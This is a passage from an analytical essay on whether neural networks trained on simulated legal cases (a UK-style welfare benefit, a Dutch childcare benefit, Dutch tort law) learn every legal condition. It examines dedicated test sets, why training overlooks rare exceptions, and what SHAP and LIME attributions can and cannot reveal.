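Bench-Capon and Steging et al. built dedicated tests only for the two conditions they suspected the networks had not learned, so a reader could easily conclude that the networks had learned the other four. Rijsbosch checked this by building a dedicated set of 10,000 cases for each condition and averaging the results over 100 runs.

His one-layer networks, trained on 2,400 multi-failure cases, scored 98.64% on the ordinary test and 74.21% on single-failure cases. Their results on the dedicated sets appear below. The refusal rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming that the networks approve every eligible claimant. Because the networks made a few errors on the ordinary test, the true rates could be about three points higher.

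| Condition tested | Accuracy | Implied refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not absent | 85.18% | 70% |
| Spouse | 84.48% | 69% |
| Capital | 78.77% | 58% |
| Contributions | 76.87% | 54% |
| Age and sex | 59.15% | 32% |
| Distance and patient type | 50.53% | 1% |

So the networks had not properly learned any of the six conditions. The benefit exists to pay for visits to a husband or wife, yet these networks would approve almost a third of the claimants who are not married to the patient but meet every other condition. Bench-Capon's calculation assumed a network that had learned four conditions and nothing about the other two. These networks used five conditions to varying degrees and one hardly at all. That difference would also explain why the networks trained on 2,400 cases, both in 1993 and in 2021, scored well below 83.3% on single-failure cases.

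The same thing happened with a benefit closer to real law. Rijsbosch wrote a simplified version of the Dutch childcare benefit, with six conditions, 15 relevant features and 85 noise features. He took the number of features and the number of training cases, 28,000, from reports on a risk model that the Dutch tax authorities had used. The one-layer networks scored 98.57% on the ordinary test and above 98% on the dedicated sets for the two simple yes/no conditions. But they scored only 62.85% on the set for the condition that an applicant has Dutch nationality or a valid residence permit. Half the cases in that set are ineligible, so the networks would have approved about three quarters of the applicants who failed only this condition.

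These results come from a student project in the same research group, and other groups may not have repeated them. But the scores are similar to those in the 2021 replication on the tests that both used.

### Similar tests in software and language research

Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing in software development, where a programmer runs one small part of a program on inputs with known correct outputs. A dedicated test set has the same purpose, but a trained network has no separate component for the age condition. The tester isolates the condition by choosing the cases, and every case still goes through the whole network. A programmer can use a failed unit test to find roughly which code to correct, but a failed dedicated test identifies a condition that nobody can repair by editing one weight.

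Researchers who test language systems arrived at similar methods. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, is modeled on software testing. Testers write many short sentences that each require a particular ability, such as understanding negation, and count the failures for each ability. In the same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to existing test examples, typically to change the right answer.

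Tests of grammar use an especially strict form, the minimal pair. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) defines a minimal pair as two sentences that differ in exactly one element, where one sentence breaks a grammatical rule. The model gets credit if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the systematic use of such pairs on language models to work by Marvin and Linzen in 2018. BLiMP followed two years later with 67,000 English pairs in 67 datasets, and researchers have since made versions for other languages. The 84-year-old claimant and the same woman at 40 would be a minimal pair in this sense.

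*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) applies the idea to language models that write programs. Each task description leaves one detail open, such as whether the links in a graph can be followed in only one direction, and two rules, A and B, settle that detail differently. The experimenters change only the expected outputs in the tests that the model receives, and check whether its program changes accordingly. A program counts as following a rule only if it passes every input for that rule. The experiment also includes versions in which the description states the rule, to check that the model can implement it. The simplified benefit served the same purpose for the 2021 networks.

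The legal tests could also adopt the rule that a network must decide both cases in a pair correctly. A network would get credit for the age condition only if it approved a claimant at a qualifying age and refused the same claimant at a lower one. A network that always gave the same answer would then score zero, and the 52.14% on the age set would become about 17%, which is much harder to mistake for partial success.

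### What the tester has to know

The main limitation is that someone must already know the condition to write a dedicated test for it. Bench-Capon pointed out that without prior knowledge of the rule, he could not have told that the conditions his networks had found were incomplete. Inspecting the weights could not replace that knowledge, because even after a retrained network had learned the five-year difference between men and women, its raw weights did not indicate that sex mattered more than some of the noise features. Attribution methods do not require a test for each condition, but Steging and colleagues found that two of them, SHAP and LIME, could not fully expose an unsound rationale.

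One objection to such test sets is that anyone who knows all six conditions can write a short program to apply them, and so has no need for a neural network. Rijsbosch similarly writes that people do not normally use these networks where they know the subject almost perfectly. Bench-Capon concedes that building tests from a growing understanding of the law begins to resemble developing a rule-based system, the work that neural networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

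I think one condition can be tested without a full definition of the others. Suppose that a benefit requires pensionable age and also "good cause" for a late claim, which nobody can define precisely. The tester can take real claimants whom officials rightly approved, change their ages to 40 and leave everything else alone. These claimants had good cause, whatever it means, so if age is a strict requirement, the right answer is now refusal in every case. The method needs correct approvals to start from and a change that does not affect any other condition.

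These test sets cannot test for a condition that nobody has listed, so a network could pass all six tests and still lack a seventh condition that the tester forgot. If the tester generates the cases from scratch, the omission also makes some expected answers wrong. Some claimants labelled eligible would fail the forgotten condition, and a network that had learned it from real decisions would be marked wrong for refusing them.

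Test sets need extra care when two conditions share a feature. In the tort-law data, the violation of a statutory duty matters to two conditions, so Steging and colleagues could vary it in the imputability test only in ways that kept the other condition satisfied. Features can also depend on each other. In the childcare data, for example, someone who does not work cannot have working hours. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify how to construct the test sets. They hoped to develop this further, for instance with Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies.

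### Cases that hardly ever occur

Varying a feature over its full range produces some unrealistic claimants. The 2021 age set includes children of 5, 10 and 15 who are married to the patient and have paid at least four years of contributions. They make up 6 of the 23 ineligible combinations. A network could refuse all of them, for a refusal rate of 26%, without refusing any adult for being too young. Mistakes about these children would do no harm in practice, since nobody will make such a claim.

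Language researchers face a similar problem when a model gives a sentence a low probability only because its words are rare. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs for the Tatar language, avoids this by using real word forms that are wrong only in their context, so a model that fails a pair does so because of the grammar, not unusual wording. A legal tester could likewise leave out the married children and concentrate on ages at which people could plausibly apply.

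That would not fully remove the difficulty, because even plausible single-failure cases may be rare in the training data. With the 2021 feature ranges, only about one multi-failure case in 1,700 fails on age alone. The network may fail the test because it saw so few such cases in training, but its decision would still be wrong for a 58-year-old who applies.

How much the failure matters depends on how many such people apply. If s is the share of all claims that fail only on the tested condition, and r is the network's refusal rate for those claims, then the share of all decisions that are wrong for this reason is

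$$s \times (1 - r)$$

The network with a 17% refusal rate for age wrongly approves the other 83% of claims that fail on age alone. If one claim in 1,700 fails this way, these errors make up about 0.05% of all decisions. If one in ten does, they make up 8.3%. The dedicated test measures only the refusal rate, r, and only for the mix of ages it contains. Real applicants who are too young would probably be in their fifties, and a network that has learned only that young children don't qualify would approve all of them.

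## Why training passes over some conditions

Training changes a network's weights only when its output differs from the correct answer. In the software that Steging and colleagues used, the correction for each case starts from the difference between the two:

$$\delta = p - y$$

Here p is the network's output and y is the correct answer, 1 for an eligible claimant and 0 for an ineligible one. The program works backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight in proportion to δ and to that weight's effect on the output. A case that the network already decides correctly and confidently barely changes the weights.

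If the network already uses the spouse and contribution conditions, its output for a 23-year-old woman who is not the patient's spouse and has only two contributions might be 0.001. The correction is then tiny, and her case adds almost nothing to what the network learns about age. For a 40-year-old woman who meets the other five conditions, the output might be 0.99, and the correction would be about a thousand times larger.

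### How the errors run out

At the start of training the weights are random, so nearly every case produces a large correction. Age gains some weight at this stage, because every eligible claimant is at least 60 and about two thirds of the ineligible ones are younger. As the network gets better at applying the easier conditions, its outputs for ineligible claimants fall towards 0 and the corrections shrink. After that, large corrections come only from ineligible claimants who meet every condition the network already uses.

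A network that ignores both age and distance gets very few cases wrong in multi-failure data, about 6 in 2,400 by the earlier count. About three of the six fail both conditions, and the network stops getting these wrong as soon as it learns either one. Of the rest, one or two claimants fail only because they are too young, and about one fails only because of distance. Single-failure data of the same size contains 400 such cases, 200 for each condition.

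Steging and colleagues trained their networks in batches of 50 cases and adjusted the weights once per batch. One pass through 2,400 multi-failure cases takes 48 batches, and only about one batch in eight contains any of the six informative cases. With single-failure data, an average batch contains about eight informative cases.

Training can also end before the network has learned the exceptions. Bench-Capon treats a network as converged once it gives good outputs for a preset number of training cases. If that number leaves room for six errors in 2,400 cases, training can stop while the network still ignores both conditions.

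A larger set of the same kind has more informative cases, about 117 in 50,000, but their share is still about 0.23%, so the average correction per case for ignoring the two conditions is no stronger.

The table compares the number of claimants who fail only one condition with the scores of one-layer networks on the dedicated test sets. The counts are the author's estimates, and the scores come from Steging and colleagues. The last row covers the simplified benefit, which has only the age and distance conditions.

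| Training data | Fail on age alone | Fail on distance alone | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefit, 2,400 multi-failure | 1.4 | 1.1 | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Full benefit, 50,000 multi-failure | 29 | 22 | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Full benefit, 2,400 single-failure | 200 | 200 | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Full benefit, 50,000 single-failure | about 4,170 | about 4,170 | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Simplified benefit, 50,000 multi-failure | 6,250 | about 4,770 | 99.7% | 97.8% |

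The scores follow the number of informative cases much more closely than the size of the training set. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases scored 26 points higher on age and 21 points higher on distance than those trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases.

The rows differ in other ways too, so the table is not a controlled test. The simplified benefit is the clearest example. Networks trained on it scored between 99.6% and 99.9% on the age set and between 97.8% and 99.1% on the distance set, across all three network sizes and both kinds of training data. But Steging and colleagues removed the noise features and the other four conditions in one step, so the experiment can't show how much removing the noise features contributed to these scores. The change also raised the number of cases that fail on a single condition from about 50 to about 11,000. Their explanation is that an ineligible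 claimant can now fail at most two conditions, which makes multi-failure data nearly as demanding as single-failure data.

### Conditions whose features predict nothing alone

Networks miss some conditions much more than others, and the number of informative cases doesn't explain the difference. The form of the condition also matters, because only some features help a network from the first steps of training. The next table shows how accurate a classifier is on multi-failure data if it uses only the listed features and treats every other condition as satisfied (again the author's calculation).

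| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of contributions | 92% |
| Capital | 88% |
| Age and sex | 84% |
| Age, with a threshold of 60 for everybody | 83% |
| Spouse | 79% |
| Absence | 79% |
| Distance and patient type, combined correctly | 79% |
| Distance alone | 50% |
| Patient type alone | 50% |
| Sex alone | 50% |

Distance and patient type are as useful together as the spouse feature, but each is worthless by itself. This is the exclusive-or pattern. A single weighted sum cannot represent it, as a short proof shows. Let a be 1 if the claimant lives far away and b be 1 if the patient is an in-patient. The condition should hold when exactly one of them is 1, so a sum with weights u and v and a constant c would have to satisfy

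$$u + c > 0, \qquad v + c > 0, \qquad c < 0, \qquad u + v + c < 0$$

Adding the first two gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2c < 0, which is a contradiction.

A network with a hidden layer can get around this. One hidden node can respond to near in-patients and another to distant out-patients, and the output node can add the two. But training starts from small random weights, with which the network behaves much like a single weighted sum. At first, distant claimants with an out-patient spouse raise the weight on distance, and distant claimants with an in-patient spouse lower it by about the same amount. These changes cancel out, and learning the easier conditions may remove most of the errors before the network can combine the two features. This account follows from how training works, but the legal papers report only finished networks, so nobody has confirmed it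 by tracking the weights during training.

The spouse and distance conditions allow a fairer test of the effect of a condition's form than most pairs, because they are otherwise matched in the data. Each holds for half of randomly drawn claimants. In 2,400 multi-failure cases, about one claimant fails only the spouse condition and about one fails only the distance condition. Rijsbosch's networks refused about 69% of the test claimants who failed only the spouse condition, but about 1% of those who failed only the distance condition. If he kept the 2021 feature ranges, the number of informative cases cannot explain this gap.

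The same comparison shows that a network can learn a simple condition fairly well without seeing many claimants who fail only that condition. It can learn most of the spouse condition early on from claimants who fail several conditions, because not being the patient's spouse predicts refusal by itself. Distance alone does not predict refusal, so the network depends much more on the rare claimants who fail only the distance condition.

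Sex poses a different problem because it affects eligibility only between ages 60 and 64. Even 2,400 single-failure cases would include only about eight ineligible men in that range, and 50,000 would include about 160. Steging and colleagues found that networks trained on the larger single-failure set had turning points at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men.

Other learning programs have trouble with other conditions. In a survey of earlier work on the benefit data, Steging and colleagues report that HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions, reached high accuracy without any rule about contributions. Contributions were also the hardest condition for CN2, the rule learner that Možina and colleagues used. A rule learner needs ten rules to cover every pair of missing contributions, while a network can add up five inputs and compare the total with a threshold. So a program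 can miss a condition in this data with little loss of accuracy, and the learning method helps determine which condition it misses.

### How noise features can absorb the exceptions

With only six informative cases, a network may also learn to refuse those six claimants without learning why they are ineligible. The 52 noise features make this easier. The chance that all six claimants fall in the same half of a given noise feature's range is about 1 in 32, so one or two of the features should group them this way by luck. Such a feature correlates with ineligibility in the training data, although about half of the eligible claimants fall in the same half of its range.

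A hidden node can do better by combining all 52 values. Suppose each noise feature is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a node's weights copy the noise values z of one wrongly approved claimant. For a claimant with noise values z′, the node computes

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{52} z_i z'_i$$

The value of s is about 52 for the copied claimant and averages 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2. She is about seven standard deviations away from the rest, so the network can refuse her without affecting any of the 1,200 eligible claimants. Once it does, her case no longer produces an error or the correction that would have moved the network towards the age condition. The node is useless on new cases because nobody else has her noise values.

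This works much less well with 117 exceptions. In a network with 12 hidden nodes, each node would have to recognise about ten claimants. Those claimants would stand out by only about 2.3 standard deviations, and more than 200 of the 25,000 eligible claimants would score as high. Using age and distance then reduces the error more effectively, which may be one reason the larger multi-failure set helped.

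There is little evidence that this happened. Bench-Capon ranked the features by their apparent influence, found two noise features above sex, and suspected a spurious correlation. But he concluded that irrelevant features had little effect on performance or rationale, though he gives no results for networks trained without them. The networks trained on 50,000 single-failure cases learned the conditions even with all 52 noise features present. Removing the noise features doesn't guarantee success either. Steging and colleagues describe an attempt to mine the benefit data for association rules, which state that certain facts tend to occur together. The researchers had removed the irrelevant features and sorted the ages into bands that matched the rule, but they still had difficulty with distance and patient type.

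A direct test of accidental fitting would be to train networks on multi-failure data with all six conditions and no noise features, and compare them with the original networks. The papers on the benefit discussed here do not report such a test. They also do not give accuracy on the training cases, which would show whether the networks had fitted the exceptions. Accidental fitting is therefore a plausible but untested contributor.

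### Dutch tort law, where the missing condition is simple

All ten yes/no facts in the tort-law experiment are relevant, so it has no noise features. Steging and colleagues first trained networks on 5,000 cases that covered all 1,024 possible combinations of these facts, and the networks scored between 99.5% and 100% on every test. The researchers then reduced the training set to 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair the damage.

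This smaller set covers 362 of the possible cases, or 35.35%. That number exactly equals all 112 cases with a duty plus 250 different cases without one. The networks had apparently seen every positive case in training, which would explain why they made no reported mistakes on positive cases. They had seen far fewer of the informative negative cases. On average, the training set would contain about 4 of the 16 cases that lack only imputability and about 15 of the 56 that lack only unlawfulness.

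The table shows the results after training on 500 cases. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies on the dedicated sets, assuming that in every error the network found a duty where none existed.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Cases lacking only unlawfulness, misjudged | Cases lacking only imputability, misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.45% | 97.24% | 22% | 70% |
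| Two | 99.03% | 98.27% | 13% | 45% |
| Three | 98.23% | 96.83% | 21% | 68% |

A network that memorised the training cases and found a duty in every unseen case would misjudge about 73% of the cases in each of the last two columns. On imputability, the one-layer and three-layer networks did only slightly better than that. On unlawfulness, networks of all three sizes did much better, so they must have generalised to many combinations they had not seen.

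The networks learned unlawfulness better than imputability, even though unlawfulness is the more complicated condition. Under the Dutch civil code, an act can be imputed to a person through fault, by law or by common opinion. Any one of these is enough, so a single weighted sum can represent imputability. Unlawfulness also depends on whether a ground of justification excuses the violation of a right or a statutory duty. The networks probably learned it better because it fails in 320 of the possible cases, while imputability fails in only 128, and about four times as many training cases fail on unlawfulness alone as on imputability alone.

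The formulas in the papers swap the names of two conditions, unlawfulness and imputability. They use "unlawfulness" for the condition about fault, law and common opinion, which is imputability under the statute. The sizes of the test sets, 128 and 168 cases, also fit only the statutory naming. The paper's restriction on statutory-duty violations therefore belongs to the unlawfulness set, although the text assigns it to the imputability set.

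### The 87.5% figure

The table gives the three-layer networks an error rate of 68% on imputability, but Steging and colleagues report 87.5%, based on a mean output of 0.875 over 50 runs.

The difference cannot come from outputs that lie between 0 and 1. If 68% of the outputs are above 0.5 and the other 32% are below it, the mean can be at most

$$0.68 \times 1 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.84$$

For unlawfulness, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The reported mean output for lawful acts is 0.018, but the accuracy implies that the networks misjudged about 21% of these acts, which would put the mean at 0.105 or higher.

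Both reported means are consistent with the decisions of a single network, because 14 of 16 is 0.875 and 1 of 56 is 0.018. The most likely explanation is that the outputs come from one training run and the accuracies from all 50. The figures are the same in the first version of May 2021, the conference paper and the workshop paper. A later extended abstract covers only the welfare benefit and omits the figures.

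The accuracies are the safer basis because they come with standard deviations over the 50 runs. They support the claim that the one-layer and three-layer networks largely failed to use imputability, but that claim is too strong for the two-layer networks, which on average decided more than half of these cases correctly.

### Shortcuts, simplicity and underspecification

Researchers outside law have studied the same problem under several names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails on more demanding ones. One example, which Steging and colleagues also cite, is an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but the spouse and contributions conditions that the benefit networks use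 are part of the legal rule. The networks' shortcut is to use only the conditions that settle nearly every case.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple patterns. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which a simple feature and a more complex one each predicted the answer. The networks could rely on the simple feature and ignore the complex one entirely. The closest legal counterpart is the comparison of spouse and distance, although neither condition is enough to decide every case. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the bias suited image tasks but could be a handicap on tabular data, meaning rows of recorded facts like the benefit cases, though they did not test legal rules.

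*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) describes a mechanism close to the one at the start of this section. Once a network has reduced its error using some features, too little error remains for it to learn the others. This mechanism fits the benefit results well, but confirming that it explains them would require measuring the corrections during training.

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed this in several applications, including medical imaging, and found that even changing the random starting weights could produce such differences.

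The 2021 replication shows the same pattern on a legal rule. For one-layer networks trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases, the standard deviation over 50 runs was 0.03 points on the ordinary test and 3.87 points on the age set. Networks that performed almost identically on ordinary claims therefore produced quite different results for under-age claimants. Each run used new data and new starting weights, so the experiment does not show which caused the spread.

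## What attribution methods reveal and what they miss

Attribution methods are another way to find out which facts a trained network uses. They score every feature by how much it contributed to the network's output, and the user then checks whether the facts that ought to matter have high scores.

### The inverted network of 1993

Bench-Capon tried an early form of attribution. He trained a network on reversed data, with the decision as the input and the 64 features as the outputs. He then entered a 1, for "entitled", and read off the value of each feature. Every feature ranged from 0 to 1, so a feature unrelated to the decision should have come out near 0.5. He ranked the features by their distance from that value.

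The table shows some of his results. The last column gives the average value of each feature among eligible claimants, assuming the ranges from 2021.

| Feature | Output of the inverted network | Average among eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 | 0 |
| Contributions (five features) | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
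| Highest noise feature | 0.776 | 0.50 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | about 0.50 |
| In-patient status | 0.409 | 0.50 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Spouse, absence and capital stand out, but distance and in-patient status were not in Bench-Capon's top twelve. He thought this was unavoidable, because an eligible claimant can live at any distance as long as the patient type fits. Steging and colleagues add that both features would score 0.5 even if a network had learned the condition perfectly.

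The last column points to a more basic problem, which is that the scores seem to describe the data more than the classifier. A network that has to produce 64 features from a single decision does best if it outputs each feature's average among entitled claimants, and most of the values are close to that. Age scored 0.779 even though two of the three classifiers ignored it, because entitled claimants are old regardless of how a classifier uses age. The scores are also imprecise, because a noise feature averaged over 1,200 claimants should be very close to 0.5, and one came out at 0.776.

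### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because they query the trained classifier itself. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. That model's coefficients are the scores.

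LIME's scores depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a network applies the distance condition correctly, and the claimant lives 10 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient. If the copies stay within 5 miles of her actual distance, only changing the patient type affects the output, and distance scores zero. If the copies cover all distances from 0 to 100 equally, both features score zero, because LIME's linear model cannot represent an exclusive-or pattern. Practical settings lie between these extremes, but the example shows that LIME can give a low score to a feature that the network uses correctly.

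SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is based on Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed these in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants, and in SHAP the participants are the features. The method measures how much the expected output changes when a feature's actual value replaces a random one. It averages this change over every set of other features whose values could already be fixed. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, write the score of feature i as

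$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Here d is the number of features and S is a set of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the expected output when the features in S keep the claimant's values and the rest come from background data, usually the training cases. The fractions in front give every set size the same total weight.

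Attribution methods commonly fill in the remaining features in one of two ways. The interventional version draws them regardless of the fixed ones, so it can combine one claimant's age with another's contribution record. The observational version draws them only from background cases that share the fixed values. Most practitioners use the interventional version because it is much easier to compute.

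The scores for a case always add up to the difference between its output and the average output over the background data, a property called completeness. In balanced data, the scores of an approved claimant add up to about 0.5, whether the network uses six conditions or four. If a network ignores a condition, the other features' scores make up the difference, so the omission can't be detected from the total.

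With 64 features, the formula runs over 2⁶³ sets for each feature. The software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of sets.

### Two examples small enough to work out

With only two features, the formula reduces to the average of two comparisons:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(A) - v(\emptyset)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(A,B) - v(B)\big)$$

Suppose a benefit has two conditions, A and B, each true for half of all claimants and independent of the other. For a claimant who meets both, a classifier that applies the rule has an expected output of 1/4 before either condition is fixed, 1/2 with one fixed and 1 with both. SHAP averages each condition's contribution over the two orders in which they can be fixed, so each scores ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 0.375. A classifier that looks only at A has an expected output of 1/2 until A is fixed and 1 afterwards, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0, which in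 this case correctly shows that the classifier ignores B.

The second example uses only the distance condition. Half the patients are in-patients, distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles, and the claimant is again the wife of an in-patient 10 miles away. One network changes its decision at 50 miles, as the rule requires, and the other at 30.

| | Switches at 50 miles | Switches at 30 miles |
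|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only patient type fixed | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Only distance fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Score of patient type | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score of distance | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The second network wrongly decides every case between 30 and 50 miles, a fifth of all cases. Its scores still suggest, correctly, that it uses both features. Averaging over all claimants doesn't help. The mean absolute scores are 0.29 for patient type and 0.21 for distance, against 0.25 each for the correct network. Nobody could tell from these numbers that a threshold is off by 20 miles without the correct rule's scores for comparison.

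Some researchers also score pairs of features, and the standard interaction score is v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅). In this example it is 0.5 for the correct network, 0.7 for the one that switches at 30 miles, and 0 for a network that uses only distance. A nonzero score therefore shows that a network combines the two features, which the inverted network's single-feature scores could not show. But it is no better than single-feature scores at showing whether the network combines them correctly.

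### What the 2021 study found

Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to their benefit networks in twelve scenarios, which combined three network sizes, two kinds of training data and two amounts of it. For each scenario, they averaged the SHAP scores over 500 cases from an ordinary multi-failure test set and charted the 20 features with the highest averages. LIME has no method for combining explanations, so they examined LIME explanations for ten cases per scenario, 120 in all, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results.

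The table sets their findings on the distance condition beside the accuracy of the one-layer networks on the dedicated distance set.

| Training data | SHAP scores of patient type and distance | Accuracy on the distance set |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 multi-failure | Patient type not in the top 20, distance about level with noise | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | Both high | 85.77% |
| 50,000 multi-failure | Both high | 64.44% |
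| 50,000 single-failure | Both high | 97.17% |

With the smallest amount of multi-failure data, SHAP revealed the gap. The 52 noise features served as a baseline because they have no bearing on the decision, so a relevant feature that scores no higher than they do may be one the network ignores. Rijsbosch found the same with a three-layer network, where even a random noise feature had more influence than distance or patient type.

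For a network trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases, SHAP gave high scores to every relevant feature except sex, including distance. A user who saw only the SHAP chart would have accepted networks that, on average, approved about seven in ten of the claimants who failed on distance alone. The distance result had a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points over the 50 runs, so the charted network is unlikely to have done much better than average.

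For the smallest dataset, SHAP also seems to have exposed only one of the two badly learned conditions, missing the one on age. The one-layer networks trained on this dataset refused only about 17% of the ineligible claimants in the age set. Yet Steging and colleagues report that most relevant features scored high, naming sex, patient type and distance as the exceptions.

The low score for sex could simply reflect how few claimants it matters to. In a test set of 500 cases, about 15 eligible women are aged 60 to 64, and probably no man of that age meets all the other conditions. If a network applied the rule perfectly, the mean absolute scores on the age condition alone would be about 0.46 for age and about 0.025 for sex. If it ignored sex, sex would score 0, and the difference between 0.025 and 0 is easy to miss on a chart with 20 bars.

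The network trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases correctly approved the 84-year-old woman who meets all six conditions. In the explanation of that decision, most of the relevant features scored high in her favour, and her missed contribution counted against her. Sex, patient type and distance scored low. The low score for sex is appropriate because she is well past the pension age for both men and women. Patient type and distance should have mattered, though, since she would lose the benefit if her husband became an in-patient 74 miles away. The three low scores look alike on the chart, so only a reader who knows the rule can tell which of them are a problem.

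SHAP was even more misleading for Rijsbosch's childcare benefit networks. It showed that the networks trained on multi-failure data made some use of every relevant feature. Yet the same networks did very badly on the condition about nationality and residence permits, and scored only 69.21% on the one about daycare hours and the hourly rate. Rijsbosch concluded that such a SHAP chart could make someone with little knowledge of the subject more willing to accept an unsound network.

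### How a feature can score high when its condition is not enforced

One of the comparisons in a SHAP score is close to a dedicated test. For age, it is the difference between the network's output for the claimant and the expected output when only her age varies. If the network uses all twelve relevant features and ignores the noise, this comparison gets one twelfth of the weight in the score for age. The rest goes to comparisons in which other features vary too.

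Suppose a classifier approves everyone who meets at least five of the six conditions, each represented by a single yes/no feature. Someone who fails only the age condition or only the marriage condition still gets the benefit. The same is true of the other four conditions, so the classifier ignores all six. It approves every claimant in single-failure data and scores 50%.

A network that ignores one condition is still very accurate on multi-failure data, because few ineligible claimants fail exactly one condition. Its accuracy is 98.4% if claimants have an even chance of meeting each condition, and about 99.6% with the 2021 ranges.

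SHAP scores are nearly the same for this classifier and the correct rule. For an eligible claimant, with the even-odds data as background, each condition scores 0.083 under the correct rule and 0.081 under the five-out-of-six classifier. With the other five conditions fixed, each condition contributes zero to the classifier's score, but the comparisons with fewer conditions fixed make up for nearly all of that loss. Meeting a condition helps a claimant under this classifier because it compensates for failing another, which the law doesn't allow.

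The trained networks show a similar but less extreme pattern. Rijsbosch's one-layer networks refused between 32% and 70% of the claimants who failed just one of the five conditions other than distance. That would fit a network in which each failure counts as evidence against the claimant, but one failure is often not enough for a refusal. It may also explain why age looked well used in the 2021 chart. Nobody seems to have checked this directly by testing the networks on claimants who fail two or three conditions.

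A high SHAP score is good evidence that the network's output depends on a feature for at least some inputs, but not that the network enforces the legal condition the feature belongs to. If the scores are exact interventional SHAP values, a nonzero score proves this dependence, because a feature that never affects the output always scores zero.

The observational version doesn't guarantee even that much. A network that ignores age but applies the other five conditions correctly to multi-failure data approves about half of all claimants. It approves about 76% of those who have reached pensionable age, because most of them are eligible. The observational version credits age for this difference, even though changing a claimant's age would never change the network's output.

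### When a low score does not mean neglect

A low score doesn't always prove that a network ignored a feature, because a feature that matters can get a low score in several ways. It does prove this in the simple example with A and B, and in the 2021 study a low score correctly pointed to the distance condition.

One problem is that contributions can cancel within a single case. Suppose a network's distance threshold is 5 miles and the claimant's husband is an in-patient 2 miles away. Fixing the patient type before the distance lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.05, because few in-patients' wives live that close. Fixing it after the distance raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The two changes nearly cancel and average to a score of 0.025 for patient type, even though the network would reject her claim if her husband were an out-patient. Averaging absolute scores over many claimants largely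 fixes this, and patient type then scores about 0.45 in this network. Averaging signed scores would let positive and negative contributions cancel again.

The background data can also hide whether a network uses a feature. Suppose a benefits office uses its own files as background, and everyone on file has reached pensionable age. SHAP then replaces a current claimant's qualifying age with another qualifying age, so the output never changes and age scores zero. It would score zero whether the network would refuse every 40-year-old or approve them all.

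Features that carry the same information cause a different problem. After Rijsbosch trained his childcare network on single-failure data, SHAP suggested that it hardly used the number of daycare hours or whether a parent worked. He took this as a sign that the rationale was still imperfect. Yet the networks scored 94.84% and 95.38% on the dedicated sets for these two conditions, which would be unlikely if they really ignored them. SHAP probably gave work little weight because the data also record working hours, which Rijsbosch set to "false" for anyone without a job, so the network can tell from the hours whether a parent works.

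A SHAP value of exactly zero for every case in the data does not prove that a network ignores a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring, but the function clearly depends on it. This is possible because interventional SHAP combines values from different cases, which produces points off the ring. The researchers chose the function's values at those points so that the contributions cancelled on the ring. They note that Slack and colleagues used artificial points of this kind in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

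They also prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values each feature can take separately, the function does not depend on that feature over those combinations, and that the converse holds. A small average score gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind if the user computes and averages the scores over these combinations. In practice, this only requires shuffling each column of the data independently before running SHAP. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual program for estimating the scores, however inaccurate its estimates are.

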